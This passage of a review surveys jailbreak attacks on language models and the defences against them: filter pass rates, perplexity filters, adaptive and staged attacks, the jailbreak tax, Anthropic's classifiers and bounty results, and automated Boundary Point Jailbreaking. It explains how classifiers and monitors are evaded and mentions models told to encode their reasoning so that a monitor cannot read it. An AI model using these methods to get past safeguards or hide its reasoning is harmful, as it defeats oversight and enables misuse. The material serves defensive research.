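The table shows their results for nine attacks on Vicuna-7B. The first column of figures gives each attack's success rate on the model alone, as judged by GPT-4. The other columns show how many of the 417 attempts got past a filter at both stages.

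| Attack | Success on the model alone | Passed OpenAI's filter | Passed Llama Guard | Passed o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search for a suffix (Adaptive) | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Genetic search for a readable prompt (AutoDAN) | 88% | 38% | 9% | 0% |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 73% | 37% | 8% | 6% |
| Rewriting with several branches (TAP) | 88% | 34% | 10% | 1% |
| Rewording inside an ordinary task (ReNeLLM) | 85% | 35% | 5% | 0% |
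| Layers of fiction (DeepInception) | 62% | 26% | 9% | 0% |
| Request split into pieces (DrAttack) | 64% | 34% | 26% | 3% |
| Encrypted request with a decryption program (CodeChameleon) | 12% | 81% | 45% | 0% |
| Readable suffix from a trained model (AdvPrompter) | 49% | 21% | 6% | 1% |

The attack that worked best on Vicuna never got past OpenAI's filter or Llama Guard. Encrypted requests were the hardest for these filters to detect, but they rarely jailbroke Vicuna.

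The pass rates include attempts in which the model refused or gave a useless answer, because the filter had nothing to flag there. They are therefore upper limits on the success rate of the whole attack. For example, 81% of the encrypted requests passed OpenAI's filter, but at most 12% jailbroke the model, so no more than 12% can have beaten both.

Results on GPT-4o were similar. With o3 as the filter, between 0% and 4% of attempts passed, depending on the attack. Crescendo, which escalates gradually, passed OpenAI's filter in 23% of attempts, Llama Guard in 4% and o3 in 1%. Llama Guard flagged 95% of Crescendo attempts at the input stage, and Xin and colleagues found that the conversation as a whole was easy to detect.

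Some of the published figures can't be right. For example, PromptGuard is listed as catching 99% of PAIR's prompts to GPT-4o at the input stage, yet 29% are listed as passing both stages. Small differences between filters therefore deserve little weight, but most of the results show attacks succeeding much less often against a filtered system than against the model alone.

The filters that stopped the most attacks also tended to flag more harmless requests. GradSafe wrongly flagged 12% of the matching harmless requests and o3 flagged 14%. PromptGuard's near-perfect record against attacks means little because it flagged every harmless request too. Llama Guard had the best balance, catching 96% of undisguised harmful requests and wrongly flagging 6% of harmless ones. InjecGuard also wrongly flagged 6%, but it caught only 47% of the harmful requests. Harmless requests that were typically flagged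 included one for a tutorial on how bomb technology had developed over recent decades and one for a poem about the Holocaust. Using o3 also cost about one US cent per conversation and took roughly 250 times as long as Llama Guard.

Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack they tried can be detected by at least one filter, and that earlier studies probably overestimated the practical danger. The evidence supports both conclusions for these attacks as published. But an operator who ran every filter to get this coverage would also get the false positives from each one. The researchers also had a limited query budget and did not make large numbers of attempts. If an attacker could try 40 versions of each request, and each version had an independent 5% chance of passing, 87% of requests would get through at least once.

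### Filtering by perplexity

GCG suffixes usually look like nonsense, so a filter can detect them without understanding what the user wants. It uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a prompt of n tokens,

log perplexity = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

A perplexity filter blocks a prompt if its log perplexity, the average negative log probability of its tokens, exceeds a threshold. Suppose a language model gives each token of an ordinary request a probability of 1 in 10, and each token of an adversarial suffix 1 in 10,000. The request alone has a log perplexity of 2.3. Adding a 20-token suffix to a 20-token request raises it to 5.8, but adding the same suffix to a 400-token request raises it to only 2.6. To keep long requests from hiding a suffix, the filter can check short stretches of text, called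 windows, and block the prompt if any window exceeds the threshold.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both versions of the perplexity filter within months of the GCG paper. On five open models, at most 1% of prompts with GCG suffixes passed the whole-prompt filter, and none passed the version with ten-token windows. They had set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in AdvBench, so the filters let through all of those requests. A perplexity filter detects strange text regardless of its subject, so another safeguard is needed for harmful requests in plain English.

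The filter also blocks strange but harmless text. On ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt version flagged an average of 6% and the windowed version 9%. Jain and colleagues consider this too many to block outright and suggest checking flagged prompts further instead.

They then attacked the filter by changing GCG's loss to reward probable text:

L = (1 − α) × L(target) + α × L(perplexity)

The weight α sets how much perplexity counts in the search. With α = 0.1, the suffixes almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one, and they jailbroke the model no more often than the plain request did. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the success rate on the model from 32% to 52% and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. These results show that GCG has trouble finding text that is both probable and effective, but a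 better search might not, a question Jain and colleagues left open.

Later attacks avoided the problem by generating readable text from the start. AutoDAN combines and varies passages of coherent text, keeping those that work best. AdvPrompter trains a language model to write readable suffixes. Xin and colleagues describe this as about 800 times faster than searching for them. Fluent text is hard for a perplexity filter to detect, but a content classifier can still flag it. Llama Guard flagged 93% of AdvPrompter's prompts for Vicuna at the input stage. To get past both kinds of filter, an attacker needs text that is fluent and looks harmless.

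### Attacks adapted to the defence

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of known jailbreaks. That shows whether it stops attacks designed for another system, but a real attacker who is blocked will change the attack. An adaptive attack is designed against the defence being tested.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but most failed more than 90% of the time against the new attacks. The automated attacks propose a prompt, score the result and use the most promising attempts to propose better ones. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also read the successful attacks to make sure that they had not merely fooled the grader.

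Only two of the 12 defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and neither was a filter. One adds a protective text, found by computer search, to every prompt, and the adaptive attacks beat it 96% to 98% of the time. The other, circuit breakers, had stopped most single-turn attacks in earlier research, but the adaptive attack succeeded against it every time.

The tests included four filters, but only against prompt injection. The attacks got past Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor more than 90% of the time, and past PIGuard 71% of the time. The attacker could see the filter's verdict and confidence score, which make it much easier to decide what to change. PromptGuard's failure is surprising because it flags harmless text so readily, although Xin and colleagues may have tested a different version.

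These results can't be applied directly to filters for harmful content. An injected instruction can look like a routine office note about deleting a temporary file, and a filter that sees it out of context has little basis for flagging it. But when an attacker asks for a nerve agent, both the request and the answer contain a forbidden subject that the attacker must hide.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest in which more than 500 people tried to beat defences against prompt injection for $20,000 in prizes. On a selected set of tasks, the contestants together beat every defence, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A defence that survives an automated attack may still fall to a person. But the researchers gave the automated attacks plenty of computing power because they wanted to learn whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that would be. A filter that an attacker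 can beat only after thousands of attempts may still be useful if the provider notices them.

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, provides better evidence about layered content filters. The researchers protected the open model Qwen3-14B with an input filter and an output filter, both made by giving Google's small Gemma 2 model instructions and a few examples. They set the filters to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which is far too many for most products but favours the defender. The harmful requests asked only for clearly dangerous help, and an attack counted as successful only if the grader gave the answer the highest possible harm score.

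An ordinary persuasion attack, with 40 rewordings of each request, never got through. A staged attack, which finds a way past each layer in turn and combines the results, succeeded on 71% of requests in the best of its four versions. The attack was black-box, but the attacker could tell which layer had blocked each attempt.

In a second test, the attacker had no such information. The researchers developed the attack on a substitute system with different filters, then transferred it to the target, where it succeeded on 33% of requests. This version took 15 hours on a high-end graphics chip, compared with 507 for the first, and needed only 40 queries per request, so monitoring would be less likely to catch it. However, the researchers chose which attacks to transfer by testing them against the target's separate components, which a real attacker might be unable to do.

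The filters gave some protection even against the staged attack, because the text needed to beat them distracted the model and made it less likely to give a useful answer. The output filter checked the answer only once it was complete, and McKenzie and colleagues say their transferred attack would not work on a filter that checks the text as the model produces it.

The researchers recommend making a filter's block look the same as the model's own refusal, and take the same time, so that an attacker can't work on one layer at a time. Software developers would then also be unable to tell the two apart. The researchers also advise companies not to release their filters, or closely related ones, to the public, which would make it harder to build a good substitute. They report finding weaknesses in the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 with the same general approach, but the success rates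 of 71% and 33% apply only to their own test system.

### Whether the answers are any good

Souly and colleagues applied their 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model that its developers had trained to comply with harmful requests, and found signs that jailbreaks make answers worse. Dolphin would have answered anyway, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers most. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on harmless exam questions.

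Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, named the effect and measured it more exactly. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, because few people can check whether instructions for a weapon are correct. They used system prompts or extra training to make versions of Llama 3.1 refuse school mathematics or multiple-choice biology, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded mathematics problems to be about things like bombs, which triggered its existing refusal training. To make sure that the rewording had not made the problems harder, they kept only those that the model could solve when the dangerous items were replaced with something harmless, such as unicorns.

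The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

The jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answers, so a refusal doesn't count as a mistake. If a model normally solves 90% of problems and solves 45% of those it answers under a jailbreak, the jailbreak tax is 50%.

The jailbreak tax, the share of a model's ability lost under attack, ranged from very little to 92% across eight jailbreaks. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples, caused almost no loss. PAIR and TAP, in which another model rewrites the request, caused the largest losses in mathematics. Rewriting may remove a number needed to solve a problem, but the losses with TAP were large even though Nikolić and colleagues had told the rewriting model to preserve essential information. Some attacks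 recovered nearly all of the original ability, so the loss came from the attack and not from the training that made the models refuse.

A developer might hope to count this loss as an extra safeguard. In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic argued against relying on it. They used their 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, to put harmless biology and science problems to Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and for each jailbreak they reported the best of ten ways of asking, as a skilled attacker would look for the one that worked. The average tax fell from 33.1% on Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% on Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. These are the accuracies behind those averages:

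| Test | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| Biosecurity knowledge (WMDP Bio) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Virology (VCT Text) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Gene cloning (CloningScenarios) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

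Most of the remaining loss on Opus 4.6 came from the cloning test. On the other four tests, accuracy fell by about three percentage points on average. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker who jailbreaks a new model may therefore lose some of its ability and still get better answers than an older model gives without a jailbreak.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and ciphers, and left out attacks such as PAIR and TAP, which had caused the largest losses of accuracy a year earlier. Their results show that newer models cope much better with ciphers and long, distracting prompts, but not how much accuracy a stronger model would keep when another model has rewritten the question. The researchers also tested only Anthropic's models, and assumed that accuracy would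 fall about as much on harmful requests as it did on harmless biology questions.

Jailbreaks may still reduce performance more on long tasks. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues had a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training carry out biology research tasks as an agent, using nine of the jailbreaks. It lost an average of 40% of its normal score. With the ciphers, they told it to encode all its reasoning and messages so that a monitor couldn't read them, but it often slipped back into plain text. The loss might be smaller with a better-designed attack, or larger if the model had to stay in cipher the whole time.

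The most useful jailbreak for an attacker gets past the filters and leaves the model's ability intact. Of the 28 jailbreaks, only Boundary Point Jailbreaking did both on every model that Zhu and colleagues tested with Anthropic's classifier. This automated black-box attack uses the classifier's decisions to find text that evades it. It got 92% to 100% of harmful biology requests past the classifier on three Claude models, which lost less than 5% of their accuracy. Versions that were better at evading the classifier did not reduce accuracy further.

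## Classifiers trained to resist universal jailbreaks

Boundary Point Jailbreaking evaded one of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a series of filters designed to stop universal jailbreaks that would give non-experts detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic described one generation in January 2025 and another in January 2026. Attackers have found universal jailbreaks for several versions, so the published tests mostly measure how much effort a successful attack takes and how many harmless requests the filter also blocks.

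### Written rules and synthetic examples

The "constitution" is a set of plain-language rules listing permitted and restricted subjects. In the version about chemical weapons, Claude may explain high-school chemistry or the properties of household chemicals, but not how to purify restricted chemicals or produce them on a larger scale. Sharma and colleagues consider the list of permitted subjects essential for keeping the classifier from blocking too much.

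Anthropic uses language models to turn the rules into training examples:

1. A model without refusal training writes requests on all the subjects in the rules, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Further programs translate the examples, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes. The meaning stays the same, so the label does too.
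4. A model that has received descriptions of known jailbreaks invents new ones, including very long prompts and whole conversations.
5. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless requests and answers, which it gets from contractors and not from its users.

The rewriting addresses the weakness that Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalisation. A classifier trained on the same forbidden request in many languages and disguises should depend less on the request's wording. In Anthropic's tests, robustness improved with more training data, more kinds of rewriting and larger classifiers. Anthropic can also respond to a new threat by changing the rules and generating new examples, without waiting for real attacks to train on.

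### Stopping an answer midway

Anthropic used these examples to train two language models, an input classifier and an output classifier that can stop an answer midway. To train the output classifier to judge unfinished answers, Sharma and colleagues use a loss with one term for each token. Let y be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and let pₜ be the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that it is harmful. The main part of the training loss is

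L = Σₜ [−y log pₜ − (1 − y) log(1 − pₜ)]

Each term is −log pₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one. Training therefore pushes the classifier to raise its estimate as early as it can when the answer is harmful, and to keep every estimate low when it is harmless. Sharma and colleagues add a smaller term for predicting the next token, as in ordinary language-model training.

The service can't undo a decision to stop an answer, so whether an answer is stopped depends on the highest estimate so far. Suppose the estimates after three tokens are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.6. The service stops at the second token, and the later drop to 0.3 makes no difference. Training should therefore treat the three estimates as 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7. Doing this from the start can make training unstable, because only the token with the highest estimate then affects the classifier.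 Sharma and colleagues start with the separate estimates and gradually switch to the highest estimate so far over the first three-quarters of training.

### Testing the prototype

Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated over two months. They had to find a single jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions, and could earn up to $15,000. Anthropic estimates that they spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Its publicity uses the low end of that range, rounded to "over 3,000 hours".

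A language model graded each answer against a checklist of technical details taken from an unguarded model's answers. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as many points as an average unguarded answer. Nine of the 113 reports succeeded on more than six of the ten questions, and none succeeded on all ten. When Anthropic required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report succeeded on more than five.

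Many of the most successful attacks exploited the grading. Attackers reworded questions until they sounded harmless, or asked for very long answers that earned points through their length. Sharma and colleagues think many high-scoring answers were much less useful than those from an unguarded model. None of the successful attacks used many-shot jailbreaking or other established methods that don't hide the harmful intent.

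Sharma and colleagues also tested a sample of the attackers' prompts on systems with different safeguards. The success rate was about 16% with no safeguards, 14% with refusal training alone, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. Nearly all the protection against these prompts therefore came from the classifiers. The rate was low even without safeguards, probably because the attackers' rewording had changed the meaning of many of the questions.

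Sharma and colleagues describe a weapon project as a series of steps, each of which needs an answer, to show why partial success might be of little use. Their most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If a project had ten steps and each had an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues present the model only as an illustration, and real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. In the bounty, only four reports succeeded on one question, while more than 30 succeeded on another. A persistent attacker can also look for a new jailbreak for whichever step is missing.

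The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which was a serious drawback. The bounty showed that people struggle to beat a very strict filter, but it did not show that they would struggle to beat one practical enough to deploy.

### A version for everyday use

Sharma and colleagues next built a more practical system. They expanded the list of harmless subjects, reset the thresholds and trained smaller classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The rules covered only chemical weapons.

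The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers, using computer-generated jailbreak prompts that included methods absent from the classifiers' training examples. They discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safeguards, so that a broken prompt would not count as a successful defence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86% of the attempts without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. However, the prompts were fixed in advance and did not adapt to the classifiers' decisions.

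On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant, but it was more noticeable on questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Broader rules seem to cause more refusals. When Sharma and colleagues used the same improved methods with rules covering all four kinds of weapon, the false-positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%.

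### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone attack a demonstration version for a week. Participants had to pass eight questions about chemical weapons in order. Anthropic classed the 339 people who passed at least one question as serious participants, and they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. In total, 13,960 people tried the demonstration and spent more than 10,000 hours on it.

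Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak. Another came close, but had to supply parts of the last answer and substantially change the prompt for some questions. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but neither had one method that worked for all eight. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

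The winners mostly used familiar methods: ciphers, role-play, prompt injection and harmless substitutes for the names of dangerous chemicals. Presumably they succeeded because they kept adapting and combining these methods until something worked.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker without expertise might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not investigate or ban people who kept triggering them. But participants had only seven days and modest prizes, and a determined group could work for much longer.

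The outcome of the challenge also depends heavily on how success is defined. Anthropic, using a strict definition, counted one universal jailbreak. But all four winning entries worked for someone who only wanted the answers, and they differed only in how much effort they took.

### Reading the request and the answer together

Cunningham and colleagues describe two weaknesses that further testing of the 2025 design exposed. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden question through harmless material, such as a long computer program, and has the model put them together, so the input classifier has no complete question to recognise. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". The result can look like a recipe to an output classifier that checks only the answer.

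Both attacks exploit the separation between the two classifiers. The 2026 design replaces these classifiers with an exchange classifier. It checks the request first, then checks the answer alongside the request, in small batches, as the model produces it. A substitution that looks innocent on its own is easier to recognise beside the instruction that set it up. Reconstruction attacks are also easier to detect, because the model often starts its answer by reassembling the hidden question.

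In a new round of tests, attackers tried to get the model to answer eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old design, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of the attacks on the old design got answers to all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got all eight answers, and it took 100 hours to find.

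Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the exchange classifier cut the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities by more than half. This is plausible, but the vulnerability counts are small. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about one time in five by chance alone. The exchange classifier also needed 50% more computation than the pair it replaced.

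### A cheap first check

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front. It checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't inconvenience the user, so a much higher false-alarm rate is acceptable there.

The smaller classifier uses about a third as much computation per exchange as the larger one, and passes on about a tenth of the traffic. If the larger classifier uses one unit per exchange, the two-stage system uses an average of 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units, less than half the computation needed to check everything with the larger classifier. Together with newer underlying models and other engineering improvements, the two-stage system used less than a fifth of the computation of the exchange classifier.

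In the bounty programme, attackers found high-risk vulnerabilities at about the same rate as before, and no jailbreak they found answered all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that ends without a universal jailbreak is therefore limited evidence about what more skilled attackers could find.

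### Probes of the model's activity

The third change made the first check much cheaper. A linear probe uses the activations that the guarded model has already computed. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the products and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here, a is the list of activations at one token, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, such a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

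Training a probe to judge unfinished answers raises a problem. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer may begin with several perfectly harmless sentences. Ordinary training would teach the probe to be suspicious of those sentences. Cunningham and colleagues instead give each token a weight in the loss that grows exponentially with its score, where a positive score means "probably harmful" and a negative one "probably harmless":

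weight of token t = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

If three tokens have scores of −2, 0 and 3, their weights are about 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.7%. In a harmful exchange, the training therefore concentrates on the part that seems harmful and mostly ignores a harmless opening. In a harmless exchange, any token with a high score also gets a large weight, so the training strongly discourages false alarms. Each score is an average over 16 tokens, which keeps a single odd word from triggering a block.

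On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe did nearly as well as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it wrongly flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked best, because their mistakes were more independent than those of two text classifiers. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic also argues that a probe is harder to fool, though the recorded attacks were not designed to fool one.

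In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges, the score that decides whether to block is

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

### What the 2026 results measure

The table shows how the four designs compare. Computation is relative to the 2025 design, which has a value of 100.

| Design | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Computation | Refusals on real traffic |
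|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports that the final system adds about 1% extra computation when it guards Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

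The refusal rate fell by less than Anthropic has publicized. The final system refused 0.05% during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic reports as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. When Cunningham and colleagues remeasured the 2025 design for their own comparison, its refusal rate was 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one.

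The evidence for the final system's greater robustness is that attackers found one vulnerability in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 queries. At the 2025 design's rate, that many queries would produce between three and four vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and payments partway through. The final system is probably more robust than the 2025 design, but the data are insufficient to establish that it is more robust than the other two designs.

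Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the criterion was narrow. To count, a jailbreak had to get the model to answer all eight questions in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would. The one high-risk attack on the final system got answers to more than five, which might be enough for an attacker who already knew the rest. The table omits attacks that got answers to five or fewer. The results also cover only weapons that could cause mass casualties, so they don't show how well Claude resists requests for scams, threats or ordinary malware.

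### The automated attack by the UK AI Security Institute

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, beat both Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers without human attackers working on each prompt. Its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* introduced the method, an automated search for text that gets a harmful question past a classifier. The institute withheld the attack texts, the code and some details of the method.

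The institute tested the results of the search on difficult questions about biological misuse that the search had not used. It scored each answer from 0% to 100% for specific technical detail, so an average of 50% doesn't mean that half the questions got complete answers.

| Target | Cost | Queries | Average score | Best of 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, attack alone | about $330 | 660,000 | 25.5% | 39.9% |
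| Constitutional Classifiers, with better prompting of the model | about $330 | 660,000 | 68% | 80.4% |
| OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 | about $210 | 800,000 | 75.6% | 94.3% |

The average score against Anthropic's system was zero without the attack and 25.5% with it. Better prompting raised the score to 68% using the same text against the classifier, so much of the shortfall had come from the model's answers rather than the filter. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak, and said it knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that had succeeded against the system. OpenAI gave similar confirmation for its input classifier, for attacks that don't start from a human-written jailbreak.

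The $330 covers only the queries for one search. Developing the method took months, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to resist less skilled people with less time and smaller budgets, and the attack doesn't show that such people can beat them. Once somebody has working software, however, the next search may cost closer to $330 than to months of salary.

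The institute also ran the search on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. On an ordinary account, the repeated blocks would probably have led to a ban long before the search was complete. The attack beats only the classifier. To get past the model's own refusal training, the institute added a simple human-written jailbreak, which it describes as much easier to develop. In 2023, by contrast, Zou and colleagues beat the model's refusals and mostly faced no filter.

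### Monitoring many requests at once

Both companies developed specific countermeasures after the institute told them about the attack. But the institute doubts that better classifiers alone will solve the problem, because the attack is a general method and not a particular prompt. If a company trains its classifier to recognise one attack text, the attacker can search for another. Zhu and colleagues found high success rates for the attack in May 2026, which supports this concern.

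The institute recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests. The attack needs hundreds of thousands of queries and learns from which ones the classifier blocks. At one query per second, 660,000 queries would take more than seven days. A classifier that judges each query separately must classify the final version correctly, but a monitor that tracks the account could detect the search at any point during that week.

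Ordinary users are unlikely to produce the same pattern. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests will have an average of 0.5 blocked. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of ten or more would be below one in a billion. In practice they aren't independent, because someone like a toxicologist may trigger the filter every day for the same innocent reason. A company would therefore need to investigate before banning an account.

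Monitoring also has limits. An attacker can spread the search over many accounts, which the company then has to connect. The attacker may also be able to do most of the search on a substitute filter and send only the results to the real one, as McKenzie and colleagues did in their test of layered filters. Once a search has succeeded, using or sharing the result takes very few queries, so the company has to detect the search itself or find the attack text afterwards.

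OpenAI reports that it made GPT-6 Astra's safeguards better at using context from across conversations. After its public challenge, Anthropic likewise proposed watching for users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers, and updating the classifiers with what it learned.

### Jailbreak tests of the latest models

OpenAI's recent results show large gains in refusal training, at least on its own tests. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that the newer model resists jailbreaks better over long series of actions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes separate tests for fixed prompts and multi-turn attacks.

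These percentages are hard to compare with Anthropic's bounty results. OpenAI measured how often the model refused a set of test requests, whereas Anthropic measured how long people needed to find a jailbreak that worked on nearly all of its questions. A model that refuses 91.5% of a fixed set could still be vulnerable to a universal jailbreak. An improvement can also come partly from greater strictness. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledges that they could get in the way of harmless users. It let those users retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

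An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026, shows why it matters to test the layers separately. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared versions of the model with different safeguards. In one task, testers asked for help evading biosecurity screening. With the separate biology classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused, unlike the early version of GPT-6 Astra that SecureBio had tested the same way. Every version with the full safeguards refused. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated model that refused every request even without the classifiers.

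SecureBio would have found nothing wrong if it had tested only the complete product, but an attacker who got past the classifiers would have met almost no resistance from the early model on this task. Refusal training can therefore get worse from one model to the next, and the filter can hide the decline. SecureBio used a fixed benchmark, not an adaptive attack, so the refusals don't show how well the full system would resist a jailbreak.

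Anthropic relies even more openly on separate safeguards. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and hacking, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A universal jailbreak for Fable's biology safeguards would therefore give whoever found it much of what Anthropic reserves for approved researchers. SecurityWeek reported that participants in an outside bounty for the earlier Fable 5 had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours.

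The UK AI Security Institute has found jailbreaks for every model it has tested, but says that some safeguards now take more time, effort and expertise to break than they did two years earlier. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute said his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow set of biological misuse requests, but about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model for other kinds of harmful request. He attributed the difference to companies investing in protection against a few kinds of misuse, and said safeguards also differ greatly between companies.

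An outsider might need longer than the institute. For one series of tests of its biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of its internal monitoring models. It also switched off some safeguards and enforcement so that the testers could attack one part at a time. But the same team recorded both the five-hour and ten-minute times on the same model, so special access is unlikely to explain the gap. Because of this gap, a developer can truthfully report strong resistance to biology jailbreaks in a system card while users post other forbidden answers from the same model soon after its release.

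## Filter bypasses used in real misuse

In several documented cases, people bypassed safeguards to get images, software or stolen data, whereas researchers usually stop once they have shown that a safeguard can fail. The earliest of these cases involve image generators, whose filters researchers had already reverse-engineered.

### How image filters work and fail

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion or OpenAI's DALL·E turns a written description into a picture. It can't by itself refuse in words, as a chatbot can, so its operator relies mainly on an input filter that checks the description, an output filter that checks the picture, and careful selection of training pictures.

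Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022 with an undocumented output filter. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code how it operated. The filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts both pictures and text into embeddings, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists of numbers. It compares each finished picture with 17 forbidden concepts and blacks it out if, for any concept i,

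(a · cᵢ) / (|a| |cᵢ|) > tᵢ

Here a is the picture's embedding, cᵢ is the concept's embedding and tᵢ is a threshold. The left side, called cosine similarity, is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

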